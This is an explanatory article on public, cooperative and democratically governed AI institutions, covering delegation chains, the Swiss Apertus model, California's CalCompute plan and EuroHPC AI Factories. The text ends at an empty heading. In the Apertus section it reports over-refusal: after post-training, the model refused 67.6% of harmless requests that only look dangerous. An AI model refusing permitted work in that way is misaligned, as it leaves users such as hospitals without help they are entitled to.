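# Public, cooperative and democratically governed AI institutions

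## What it means to put AI under collective control

Collective control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of a group of citizens, members or workers to decide how to build or use an AI system, whether or not the group owns it. Several kinds of institution aim for such control. Some governments train their own language models or run their own supercomputers, and some legislators want the state to hold shares in AI companies. Cooperatives buy AI services together or run them. A cooperative belongs to its users or workers, who usually have one vote each regardless of how much they have invested. In a data trust, trustees manage data under a legal duty to the people concerned. In some cities, boards of residents review the AI and surveillance systems of city authorities. At least one AI company has trained a model on rules that members of the public helped to write.

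Most of this activity responds to concentration in the AI industry. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, describes how a few companies control most of the leading models, along with the processors and cloud systems they run on. In *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir add that these companies built on decades of publicly funded research. They recommend public AI, which usually means models or infrastructure that are publicly funded or run, open to general use and accountable to a public body. One form is the public option, a service that the state offers alongside private ones. Collective control is broader, since a trade union or a group of patients can exercise it without the state.

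### How an AI service is made and run

An AI service such as a chatbot begins with data, which includes the text, images and recordings from which a model learns. Engineers collect this material, remove duplicates and document where it came from. A group has leverage at this stage if it holds material that developers need and can refuse to share it or set conditions on its use. Copying a dataset does not use it up. But, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out, somebody has to curate it, host it and defend its licence, so a group that pools data needs rules about contributing as well as taking.

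Compute, meaning the processors and data centres that train and run models, is easier to ration than data. Officials can find a data centre, count its chips and lock people out of it, and very few companies make the chips. A public body that owns a supercomputer can therefore decide who gets time on it and ask for something in return, for example that users publish the models they train there.

Training turns data and compute into a model. During pretraining, thousands of processors work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. During post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. Citizens could write the rules for post-training without owning anything, but their influence would come late in the process. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) observe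 in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that developers already make critical safety decisions when they choose the pretraining data.

The developer then decides how to release the model. It can publish the parameters as "open weights", which others can run and adapt, or keep them private and sell access over the internet. Either way, someone must pay for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. A software library costs little to host once it is written, but a large model needs expensive processors for as long as people use it. For this reason, Tan and colleagues call open weights "inert" on their own.

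Deployment puts the model to work in a particular setting, with an interface, access to documents and staff who deal with complaints. At this stage, a school board or police department can still decide what the system is for, who may use it and when employees should disregard it. The operator also collects users' questions and corrections, which help train the next model, so whoever controls deployment also gains some control over future training data.

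A group that controls one stage of AI production may gain little if others control the rest. Garrido-Merchán argues that open weights do not reduce the concentration of power if the model was trained on undisclosed data and runs on privately held compute. *Public AI* says that most public projects will keep depending on commercial suppliers for compute, and recommends making systems gradually more public instead of waiting for a fully public one.

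### Four things that people call democratic

People call an AI system democratic when anyone can use it, public money paid for it, a group owns it, or a group makes the decisions about it. Each of these can be true without the other three. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar list from AI companies' statements: use, development, profits and governance. It warns against confusing democratisation with accessibility.

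The owner of an AI system can decide alone to make it widely available. Stability AI, a private company, let anyone who accepted its terms download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, objected to a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling such technology. But the company itself had decided on the release, and Seger and colleagues note that Mostaque did not address who should make such decisions.

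Public funding alone does not give the public control of AI. When American federal agencies buy facial recognition systems, the taxpayers who fund them get no share in the software, no use of it and no vote on it. In 2022 a government watchdog found more than 20 federal contracts, worth over $7 million in total, with companies that specialised in the technology or had awards related to it.

A model can be collectively owned without being democratically governed, open to the public or publicly funded. Suppose a credit union's depositors own it and have one vote each, and its manager has a model built to score loan applications. The depositors own the model, but they have never voted on how it scores them, outsiders cannot use it, and no public money went into it.

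Collective decision-making can also take place inside a shareholder-owned company. Meta has put policy questions to representative groups of the public, first in national pilots and later in a nearly global exercise. This kind of deliberation doesn't require public money, shared ownership or wider access to the technology. It can even lead to narrower access, because an assembly may well conclude that a drug-discovery model that can also design toxins should remain limited to licensed users.

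AI projects often combine several kinds of collective control. The French government funded the language model BLOOM, more than 1,000 volunteers developed it over a year, and its makers released it openly. The volunteers, who were self-selected AI developers, shared a fair amount of the decision-making.

The study of shared resources has long distinguished access from decision-making. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that he had described open access, a pasture without rules. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted because a defined group made and enforced rules for them. A model that anyone can download is less fragile than a pasture, since copying does not wear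 it out, but its users, like Hardin's herders, have not made any rules for it themselves.

### From the voters to the model

A group with the right to decide usually acts through others. Economists call the party on whose behalf someone acts the principal, and the party that acts the agent. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account of this relationship in 1976. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the three costs of delegation in that account as what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances ("bonding"), and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still decides differently from the principal. Together these make up the agency cost. A sensible principal does not try to eliminate the residual loss, because beyond some point further checking costs more than the errors it would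 catch.

A delegation chain forms when one agent appoints another. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analyses parliamentary government as such a chain. He considers parliamentary systems better at preventing adverse selection (picking an unsuitable agent) than moral hazard (a suitable agent slackening or misbehaving after taking office).

Suppose a city's residents want faster help with rent support applications and want no eligible family to miss out. They elect a council that promises both. Unlike the voters, the councillors soon know that the budget will pay for a chatbot but not for more caseworkers, and that the text that won a majority defines "faster" as an answer within two minutes. The housing agency, which has to carry out the text, knows from its files that the hardest applications come from people with irregular earnings, a group the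 council never discussed. The agency hires a contractor, which knows how often the chatbot failed in tests, in which languages, and whose model it rents to run the chatbot.

The model is the last link in the chain. It doesn't know things the way an official does, but its input includes each family's messages and papers, most of which no person higher up reads. It also has no career or budget to protect, which is the usual reason an agent strays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that results can still diverge from what was intended because nobody can write down an objective completely, and the system optimises what was written down. For example, a chatbot with a two-minute target may close precisely the conversations with families whose earnings are irregular. The voters would then not get what they asked for, even though every link in the chain did roughly as it was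 told.

Some American cities know less than their vendors about the AI they buy. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about how they buy AI. Five of the seven cities could not build such systems themselves. In some cities the council had to approve every contract, while in others employees could buy cheap or free tools on a purchasing card without telling the council or the IT department. Vendors did not volunteer basic facts about their products, and one team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk of false answers. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try systems behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harm had appeared. The study cannot show how common each problem is, because it covered only seven cities, most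 of them found through personal contacts.

The chain may extend further when AI systems pass tasks on to other systems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses such systems and argues that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with their speed and scale. Public ownership changes the chain less than one might expect. If the city replaces the contractor with its own engineers, they will still know more about the system than the agency does. The agency would gain the right to give them orders and read their code, which is useful if it employs someone who can understand the code.

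Formal power over AI is different from effective influence over it. Formal power is what the rules entitle people to do, such as vote, veto or dismiss. Effective influence is how far outcomes change with what people want. A city that may reject any contract but cannot test the product before signing has formal power but little effective influence. Customers who boycott a company may change its conduct even though they have no seat on its board. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that as AI takes over the work of government, voters will keep their formal power but lose effective influence, with elections continuing as before but deciding less.

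### The dispute, and five questions for judging an institution

Supporters of collective ownership say that it gives people a means of influencing AI that they now lack. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public investment, argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but does not let citizens direct it, because regulators act after developers have chosen a direction. *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on the Scandinavian tradition of designing workplace technology with workers, argues that the people a technology affects should control it, and that ownership brings both decision rights and a claim on the value produced. Sceptics answer that ownership replaces one unaccountable organisation with another. Like a company, a ministry or a cooperative's management knows more than the people it serves and has its own interests, and it may buy the system from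 the same companies as before. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) favours treating compute as public infrastructure but warns that nationally controlled AI programmes tend to fall under the influence of a few favoured suppliers. Both sides can be right about different institutions, and much depends on details that the word "public" does not specify, which five questions help to identify.

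1. Who can appoint and dismiss the operators? A vote every four years for a council that appoints an agency head is a weaker hold than a members' meeting that can remove a manager next month. Dismissal also has to be affordable. A city tied to a long contract may keep a vendor that it would prefer to lose.

2. Which decisions bind the operators? Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale. At level 0 a company or government decides alone. At level 1 it hears recommendations from the public and interprets them as it likes. At level 2 the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 the veto disappears. Level 4 removes a subtler escape, that of never asking: set conditions start a binding process automatically. At level 5 the public bodies also decide when and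 how such processes take place. A higher level is not always better, since an authority can bind itself to the verdict of an ill-informed or unrepresentative assembly.

3. Who can inspect the system? Open weights let outsiders study the finished model but not the data or the choices that produced it. Auditors who work through a company's own interface, Tan and colleagues report, often cannot verify that they are testing the version that users get. It also matters to whom the inspectors answer. In the long-lived institutions that Ostrom studied, they were the users themselves or people accountable to them.

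4. Can people leave with their data or a copy of the system? Exit protects those who lose a vote, and the threat of it may discipline an operator more than the vote does. It has to be exit at tolerable cost. A copy of a large model is of little use to a group that cannot pay for inference, and a resident who dislikes the city's chatbot can hardly take her rent-support application to another city.

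5. Does the institution need its members in order to function? A cooperative that lives on its members' fees or their data has a reason to listen to them between votes, and one that lives on a grant has less. Kulveit and colleagues regard this kind of dependence as possibly a stronger safeguard than voting, and their gravest worry is that states rich in AI would no longer need their citizens.

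## Apertus: a language model built by Swiss public universities

### The AI public option

Governments run roads and postal services that anyone may use, and some writers want them to provide AI models on the same terms. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposes that a new US federal agency build large general-purpose models and offer them to all consumers at a reasonable price. The term "public option" for such a model comes from the American health insurance debate, where it meant a government plan that people could choose instead of a private one. Companies would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards or lose customers to it.

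The public model can put pressure on companies only if their customers would consider switching to it. The analogy with roads is weak here, because most roads that were good enough in 1990 still are, whereas a language model can fall behind within a year or two. Unlike a road, a language model can also produce answers that favor a position. Its developers have to decide what it learns from, how feedback shapes its answers and whose interests come first when they try to prevent harm. Sanders and colleagues regard control of these decisions as the core of the public option, because it would let politicians and the public oversee them.

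They expected the agency to be about as large as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a yearly budget of $1.65 billion. But they were writing in early 2024, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees.

The debate revived on 31 May 2026, when the columnist Ezra Klein called in the New York Times for a publicly controlled model as good as the best private ones. He also wanted subsidised computing power for universities and public agencies, and guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems, according to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a chatbot's summary of the column. A week later Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied in the Washington Examiner with *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He predicted that a government model would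 be obsolete before it was finished and that the state would overpay for scarce chips and engineers. He also expected those in power to influence which sources the model relied on and which values it reflected. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, had already named staffing as the biggest hurdle, and thought it naive to think governments could hire and keep leading specialists just by paying more.

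Parts of the public AI movement are less interested in a government rival to ChatGPT. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that the point is to spread the ability to build AI beyond the big companies. Tan and colleagues want public money to cover a model's whole life, including running costs after training, and want publicly accountable institutions to host it. Schneier goes much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing to turn the two companies into government agencies if investors gave up on them.

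Two public universities and a public supercomputing centre in Switzerland have trained a general-purpose language model, Apertus, and released it for free. In the United States, people are still debating proposals for public AI.

### Who built Apertus, and from what

EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built Apertus on Alps, a computer supplied by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which belongs to ETH Zurich. The federal government provides most of the funding for all three institutions. Three researchers lead the project: Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, is a "strategic partner". PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* describes Swisscom's role at the launch as selling business customers access to the model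 and giving participants in programming events an interface to it. Neither of the project's two technical reports lists a Swisscom employee among its contributors.

The team released the first version on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, including Romansh, which few commercial developers make an effort to include.

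The Apertus team applied websites' opt-outs retroactively. Many websites have a robots.txt file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files at all usually check them only when they collect data, so a newspaper's pages collected in 2019 stay in the dataset even if it blocks AI crawlers in 2025. The Apertus team took the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text, and checked their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from the whole collection, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. If the team could not find a robots.txt file, it treated the text as free to use. The team also skipped about 2% of the tokens during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorize whole passages.

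This lets website owners make a decision that binds the developers, which is more power than the general public has at any other point in the project. The right is still limited because it belongs to the site's owner, who can refuse on behalf of everyone who wrote for the site. People whose words appear on someone else's site have no say.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing models further, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Both can now process images and audio, work through a problem in steps before answering, and take in four times as much text at once. Version 2.0 is in training. According to the Swiss newspaper Blick, Schlag says it will be the largest model the project's own computer can train. It will concentrate on programming, mathematics and tasks with several steps, and the team plans to release it in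 early 2027.

Nighohossian's forecast of a model that is obsolete before it is finished has not literally come true, since the Swiss have released two versions in eleven months. They also found enough staff. The report on version 1.5 credits more than 120 people at eight Swiss institutions. Universities already employ people who would like to build a large model and publish everything about it, whereas a new federal agency would have to recruit them.

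### What outsiders can check

Tan and colleagues point out that many companies publish a model's weights and little else, so outsiders cannot verify their safety claims. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say that a "fully open" project has to publish the model's weights, data, code and training recipes, and the values that guide its answers. They also publish saved copies of the model from successive stages of training.

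These copies are useful because they show which stage of training produced a behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 2.9% of them after the first stage of post-training and 67.6% after the last. Most of the rise came when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the test requests deserve a refusal, so the true error rate is lower, but a hospital or a police force might well find that the final model refuses too often. Unlike the user of an ordinary commercial chatbot, who could only complain, it can see which stage caused the problem, take the copy from before that stage and finish the training differently.

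Apertus's openness has limits. Before a release, the team tests by hand whether the model would help someone build weapons or abuse children, and a bad result can block publication. The team keeps the test criteria secret because they could help people with such plans, and outsiders have to request the report. Public documentation can also be hard to use. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the general information section of Apertus's summary 82 out of 100 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

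Anyone can read how Apertus was trained, but only an organisation with a supercomputer can repeat the whole process to check whether it produces the same model. Training the first version used up to 4,096 processors, and the additional training for version 1.5 took about 2 million processor-hours.

### How it compares with other models

Xu and colleagues compared version 1.5 with other open models in October 2026. The table gives average scores for the larger Apertus model, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5, all before post-training. OLMo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has only open weights.

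| Average score (%) | Apertus 1.0, 70B (2025) | Apertus 1.5, 70B (2026) | OLMo 3, 32B (2025) | Qwen3.5, 27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 68.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

The larger Apertus model nearly matches Qwen3.5 on multilingual tasks but trails it by more than 24 points in reasoning, mathematics and code. Qwen3.5 also has well under half as many parameters and should be cheaper to run. The smaller Apertus model compares better with models of similar size. After post-training, it followed instructions more reliably than every model the team compared it with, including those from Alibaba and Meta.

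Both Apertus models remain poor sources of facts. The larger one gave false answers to 60% of short questions about real people and things, up from 54% for version 1.0. It answered 23% correctly. But it now declines 88% of questions about made-up things, up from 62%.

These comparisons leave out the strongest closed models, so Apertus is further behind the best models than the table shows. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that works extensively with Apertus, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it was released.

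Artificialy and AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, both attribute part of the gap to openness, because a project that publishes all its data cannot use everything that a secretive company can. That may be true, but OLMo 3, whose data is also public, has fewer than half the parameters and still beats Apertus on facts, reasoning and code. Apertus's developers gave up some of that performance for other goals, such as coverage of small languages and strict rules on consent. Computing power is another constraint. Tan and colleagues write that public projects for individual languages across Europe divided a limited supply until none had enough to build a frontier model.

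### Four million downloads and seventy deployments

Within a year, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Ibrahim's (2026) article for the broadcaster Swissinfo, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the project's user community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions.

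The number of downloads is a very poor measure of use. It can overstate use, since a developer may download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it, and an automated system may fetch the same files each time a server starts. It can also understate use, since a company can download the model once and serve it to thousands of people. More than ten providers now offer Apertus in this way, including the Public AI Inference Utility, a service for the general public. Lavrovsky's figure of 70 is more informative, but it is probably too low, because nobody has to tell him what they do with their copy. It also counts a weekend experiment the same as a government service.

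The clearest case of public use is in Ticino, where the canton is moving the automated translation of its administrative documents to Apertus and runs the service in-house. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and would otherwise have to send them to a commercial provider. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs the model on its own machines to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

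The Zurich agency Liip is more critical of Apertus. It tested the model in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still fell short on Liip's most important criterion, that the sources support every part of an answer. Liip attributes one error, a wrong figure for Zurich's population, partly to the search software, which had picked an outdated document. Liip has not used Apertus for any client so far.

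Apertus is useful for some public work, and best at translation, the task for which its developers made the largest sacrifices. It hardly works as a public option in the American sense. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) quote Schlag as saying that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A model that does not compete for ordinary users gives companies little reason to lower their prices or improve their products. Apertus could still set a standard for conduct, because it shows that developers can honour opt-outs retroactively at this scale, but legislators would have to require this before any developer was bound by it.

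### Who decides what Apertus learns

The developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles for subjects on which people disagree. Its eleven articles cover matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control, and draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. The developers then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Of the replies that were not neutral, 97% were favourable.

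This survey is weak evidence of public consent. The team recruited people through an online panel and a university laboratory, which does not produce a representative sample of the country. Few people would object to an article that requires clear and accurate answers. Respondents also could not add or remove articles, so the survey might have revealed principles they disliked but not ones they thought were missing. When asked to rank the articles, they placed collective decision-making among the least important. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, the procedure belongs at level 0, where the developer decides alone, or at most at level 1, where the developer consults the public but is not bound by the results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they planned to open the Charter to wider participation.

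For the last stage of training version 1.0, the developers collected about 453,000 prompts and classed 16% of them as controversial. Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated possible answers to these prompts from 1 to 9 for how well they complied with the Charter. The developers did not use the Charter to score answers to the other 84%. For those, they used a ready-made scoring model trained on 26 million comparisons of answers, compiled by others. In version 1.5, only the smaller model went through a separate stage of training on the Charter.

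Swiss voters could probably end Apertus by electing politicians who cut its funding, but they have no practical way to change an article of its Charter. They elect the parliament, which approves the universities' funding and elects the Federal Council, the national government. The Federal Council appoints the president of each university and the board that supervises both. However, the law protects freedom of research, so none of these bodies normally tells Jaggi or Schlag what to train a model on. Citizens can also force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but that takes years, and the project would have released several new versions by then.

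This distance has a benefit that the American debate tends to overlook. Nighohossian fears that each president would bend a government model to his own views. The distance that makes it difficult for Swiss voters to change Apertus would also make it difficult for a minister. Sanders and colleagues want democratic institutions to control public AI but also insist that nobody should uproot it "every four to eight years", which is how often American voters change their president. Any election that can correct a model's values can also spoil them, and the Swiss have in effect chosen to trust professors instead.

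Users have had more influence on Apertus than voters have. After the first release, they reported that it fell into repetition or nonsense in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The developers' own tests had missed this, so they added a measure for it. Since September 2026, people who use Apertus in Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have also been able to opt in to sharing their chats anonymously with the researchers. The Apertus team has far fewer such records than commercial developers do, which gives it some reason to keep these users content. But the project can survive without them because it runs on public budgets and free computing time on Alps. Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about how large a share of that machine it should get.

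The strongest check on the developers is that others can take the model and develop it independently. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell it. A canton that objected to the Charter could start from an early version of the model, write its own principles and train on those, without asking permission. AI Singapore has already adapted Apertus to its own needs. The project's instructions for running the larger model are written for four high-end processors, which a canton can afford but a household cannot. Most individuals would therefore depend on organisations to use this right on their behalf.

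Leaving also has a downside for people outside the project. The developers respond to requests to remove personal information by changing their data filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year. The Swiss AI Initiative's download page for the model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, advises users to update every six months, but nobody can force them to. Anyone with an old copy can keep it and train away its safeguards.

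### What a weaker model is worth as a fallback

Schlag defends the project partly as insurance against losing access to foreign AI. He argued in October 2026 that this access is not guaranteed and that suppliers have already blocked models for political reasons. According to Blick, the best-known example is from June, when Anthropic blocked its model Claude because of American export controls. If a similar block permanently cut off Swiss hospitals and offices, they would still have Apertus, which no foreign government could withdraw.

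One objection is that a fallback is worth little if it cannot do the work. Magnolfi himself calls two years "enormous" in this industry. How much that matters depends on the task. Ticino's migration office would lose almost nothing if American models disappeared, since it has already chosen Apertus for its translations. A software company that relies on AI to write and test code would lose a great deal, because Apertus is weakest at coding and, according to Artificialy, still behind other open models on multi-step tasks. Apertus is therefore a fallback for the parts of the economy that need language more than reasoning. That share will probably shrink as more organisations give AI complicated work, unless version 2.0 narrows the gap.

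Comparing Apertus with closed American models hides a more awkward objection. A Swiss office that fears losing access can already download Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is far better than Apertus at reasoning, and Alibaba cannot delete a copy on a Swiss server. If the only aim is to protect against a sudden loss of access, a stored foreign model would serve most users better, and Swiss taxpayers would not have to pay to train it.

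Apertus is worth more if the interruption lasts. Tan and colleagues warn that companies can stop releasing open models or tighten the terms of future ones at any time, and that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable. A stored copy of an open model would then become outdated, and its Swiss users would not know what data went into it or how to build its successor. The better argument for funding Apertus, even though it is not the best model available, is that the money keeps a team in public employment that can train the next one.

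Even Apertus's developers could not work in isolation for long. They used Alibaba's and Meta's models to produce and grade training material, although they could keep using their copies if access were cut off. The processors in the Alps supercomputer come from Nvidia, and the US government can restrict exports of chips as well as models. The existing machine would keep running, but it cannot train a model larger than version 2.0.

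## CalCompute and the European AI Factories: publicly owned computing power

Apertus exists because a public computing centre gave its developers months of time on the Alps supercomputer. Other researchers could not use those hours. Whoever allocates time on a large computer therefore decides which models get built, before anyone can test or debate them.

The body that allocates computing time can also set terms for its use. *Public AI* recommends "conditional computing", giving out public processor time only for work that serves public goals. It also recommends that recipients follow the same openness rules as the public bodies that helped them. A computing centre can enforce such terms by cutting off projects that break them. It can no longer do this once training ends and the developers leave with the weights, so any condition on later use needs to be in a contract.

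A public allocator's power to set conditions is greatest over people who can't get computing power elsewhere. A company that dislikes the terms can rent processors from Amazon or Microsoft, which a university group can rarely afford on the same scale. The conditions therefore most affect researchers who would probably have published their models anyway. An allocator can also choose only among the projects that people propose. It can turn down a model for targeting advertisements, but it can't support one for rural clinics unless someone proposes it.

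### CalCompute: a plan waiting for money

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of it regulates companies that develop the most capable models, but one section concerns a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. The text, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency to design the cluster, but does not order anyone to build it. The consortium's report must cover costs, funding sources, governance and a process for choosing users and projects, and the agency must send it to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The state must fully own and host the platform, if possible within the University of California, and employ people who can run it.

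The Secretary of Government Operations, whom the governor appoints, fills eight of the 14 seats. Four of these go to universities and national laboratories, and four to experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly chooses three members from labour organisations whose workers AI affects, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three representatives of public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

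Labour and public-interest groups hold six of the 14 seats, enough to be heard, but one official appoints the other eight members, and the statute sets no voting rule to protect the minority. The consortium also dissolves once it delivers its report, so its members could recommend how to share out processor time but could not, as members, check whether the operators followed their advice. The Legislature does not have to accept that advice either. On the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, this is level 1, at which the authority hears recommendations but is free to ignore them.

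The section takes effect only once the Legislature appropriates funds for it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the Legislature had not done so and that the consortium therefore had no members. The spring budget papers fit this account. Neither the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) nor the Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda* (2026) listed CalCompute among the items for the agency that is supposed to house it. Both did list a request to fund another part of SB 53, which regulates private AI. The governor asked for a permanent manager and $360,000 for consultants at the Department of Technology, which has to review the Act's definitions and assess the risks of frontier models.

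The agency estimated that the consortium and its report would cost only $2.5 million, according to a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature, though it could not break the figure down. But the state expected deficits, and that same spring its Legislative Analyst's Office advised against spending $4 million a year on university teaching grants. The cluster itself would cost far more than the consortium or the grants.

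In August 2026, the state's list of required reports still showed the January deadline for the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, and no filing. The deadline is not binding without an appropriation. Funding in the budget year that began in July would have given the consortium at most six months to meet it.

Volunteers have meanwhile started on the work. In July 2026 the coalition, which simply calls itself CalCompute in its fundraising appeal, asked donors for about $13,700 to write the report that SB 53 calls for. It wanted $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power. The coalition says in the appeal that it has a mandate and that the report is due from it, but the statute gives that task to a consortium that public officials appoint. A good report from volunteers might still persuade legislators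 to pay for the official one. However, it would reflect the views of a self-selected group who all want the cluster built, without the guaranteed seats that unions and consumer groups have on the consortium.

Some California colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing AI products to rival ChatGPT rather than waiting for CalCompute (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). The University of California and the community colleges are discussing an expansion, though they continue to work with commercial providers. These projects could give students and staff an alternative to those providers sooner than CalCompute does, but a campus data centre has less reason than a state cluster to serve a small business or a city health department.

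### The European AI Factories

Europe has gone much further and already has machines running. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Since 2024 it has also set up AI Factories, which combine an AI-capable supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. By October 2025 it had selected 19.

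EuroHPC owns its largest machines, and a national research centre usually runs them. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. EuroHPC paid about half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. EuroHPC and Germany divide the computing time according to what each paid, and each allocates its own share.

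Companies apply for the European share through tracks of different sizes. The smallest grants go up to 5,000 processor-hours and the middle ones up to 50,000, while larger projects go through a fuller expert review. Start-ups and small companies can use the machines free of charge for research and innovation. The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC caps ordinary commercial use at 20% of the European share, and these users have to pay.

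EuroHPC's governing board, made up of the European Commission and the participating countries, sets the conditions of access. The countries normally send officials from their research or digital ministries. Industry associations are members of EuroHPC but advise the board without sitting on it. The European Parliament has no seat, and neither do the researchers and companies that use the machines. German voters who want more processor time for medical models would have to elect a government whose official on the board persuades the other countries' officials to change the access criteria. A panel of experts would then apply the new criteria.

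The planned AI gigafactories would give companies a larger role. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four sites with about 100,000 advanced processors each, and in April it raised the number of sites to up to five. Under its proposal of July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment, and the host countries would pay at least as much. If the countries only matched the EU, a private consortium would have to pay about two thirds. Its investors will want a return, so public control would depend on the contract's terms on processor time, prices and the choice of customers. Public ownership of the whole machine settles many of these points at Jülich, but a gigafactory would not be wholly publicly owned.

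### What a public machine could train

JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Elon Musk's company xAI says its Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 in 2025. xAI has since built a larger site nearby.

Suppose that each processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that a run lasts 90 days. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The larger version of Apertus 1.0, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table uses the Apertus run as its unit.

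| Computing time | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Training runs the size of Apertus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of 50,000 processor-hours | 0.07 | about 1/90 |
| One tenth of JUPITER for 90 days | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| All of JUPITER for 90 days | 75 | 12 |
| Gigafactory with 100,000 similar processors for 90 days | 311 | 49 |
| Colossus in 2025 for 90 days | 622 | 99 |

These figures are useful only for comparing sizes. Real runs lose time to breakdowns, Colossus contained some faster chips, and a gigafactory would probably have newer chips than JUPITER has.

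JUPITER is more capable than the ratio of one to eight suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 × 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and JUPITER could perform more than three times as many in 90 days. But climate scientists, physicists and hundreds of other users also need JUPITER, whereas the owner of Colossus can use the whole machine for one model without anyone's permission. A project given a tenth of JUPITER for three months could train another model like Apertus.

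A public body that wanted a frontier model would therefore have to buy processors and also turn away most other applicants for computing time for months. That is hard for a board on which every country wants something for its own researchers. Gigafactories would make the choice easier, but a consortium that needs paying customers may not want to turn them away.

### Who should hand out the time

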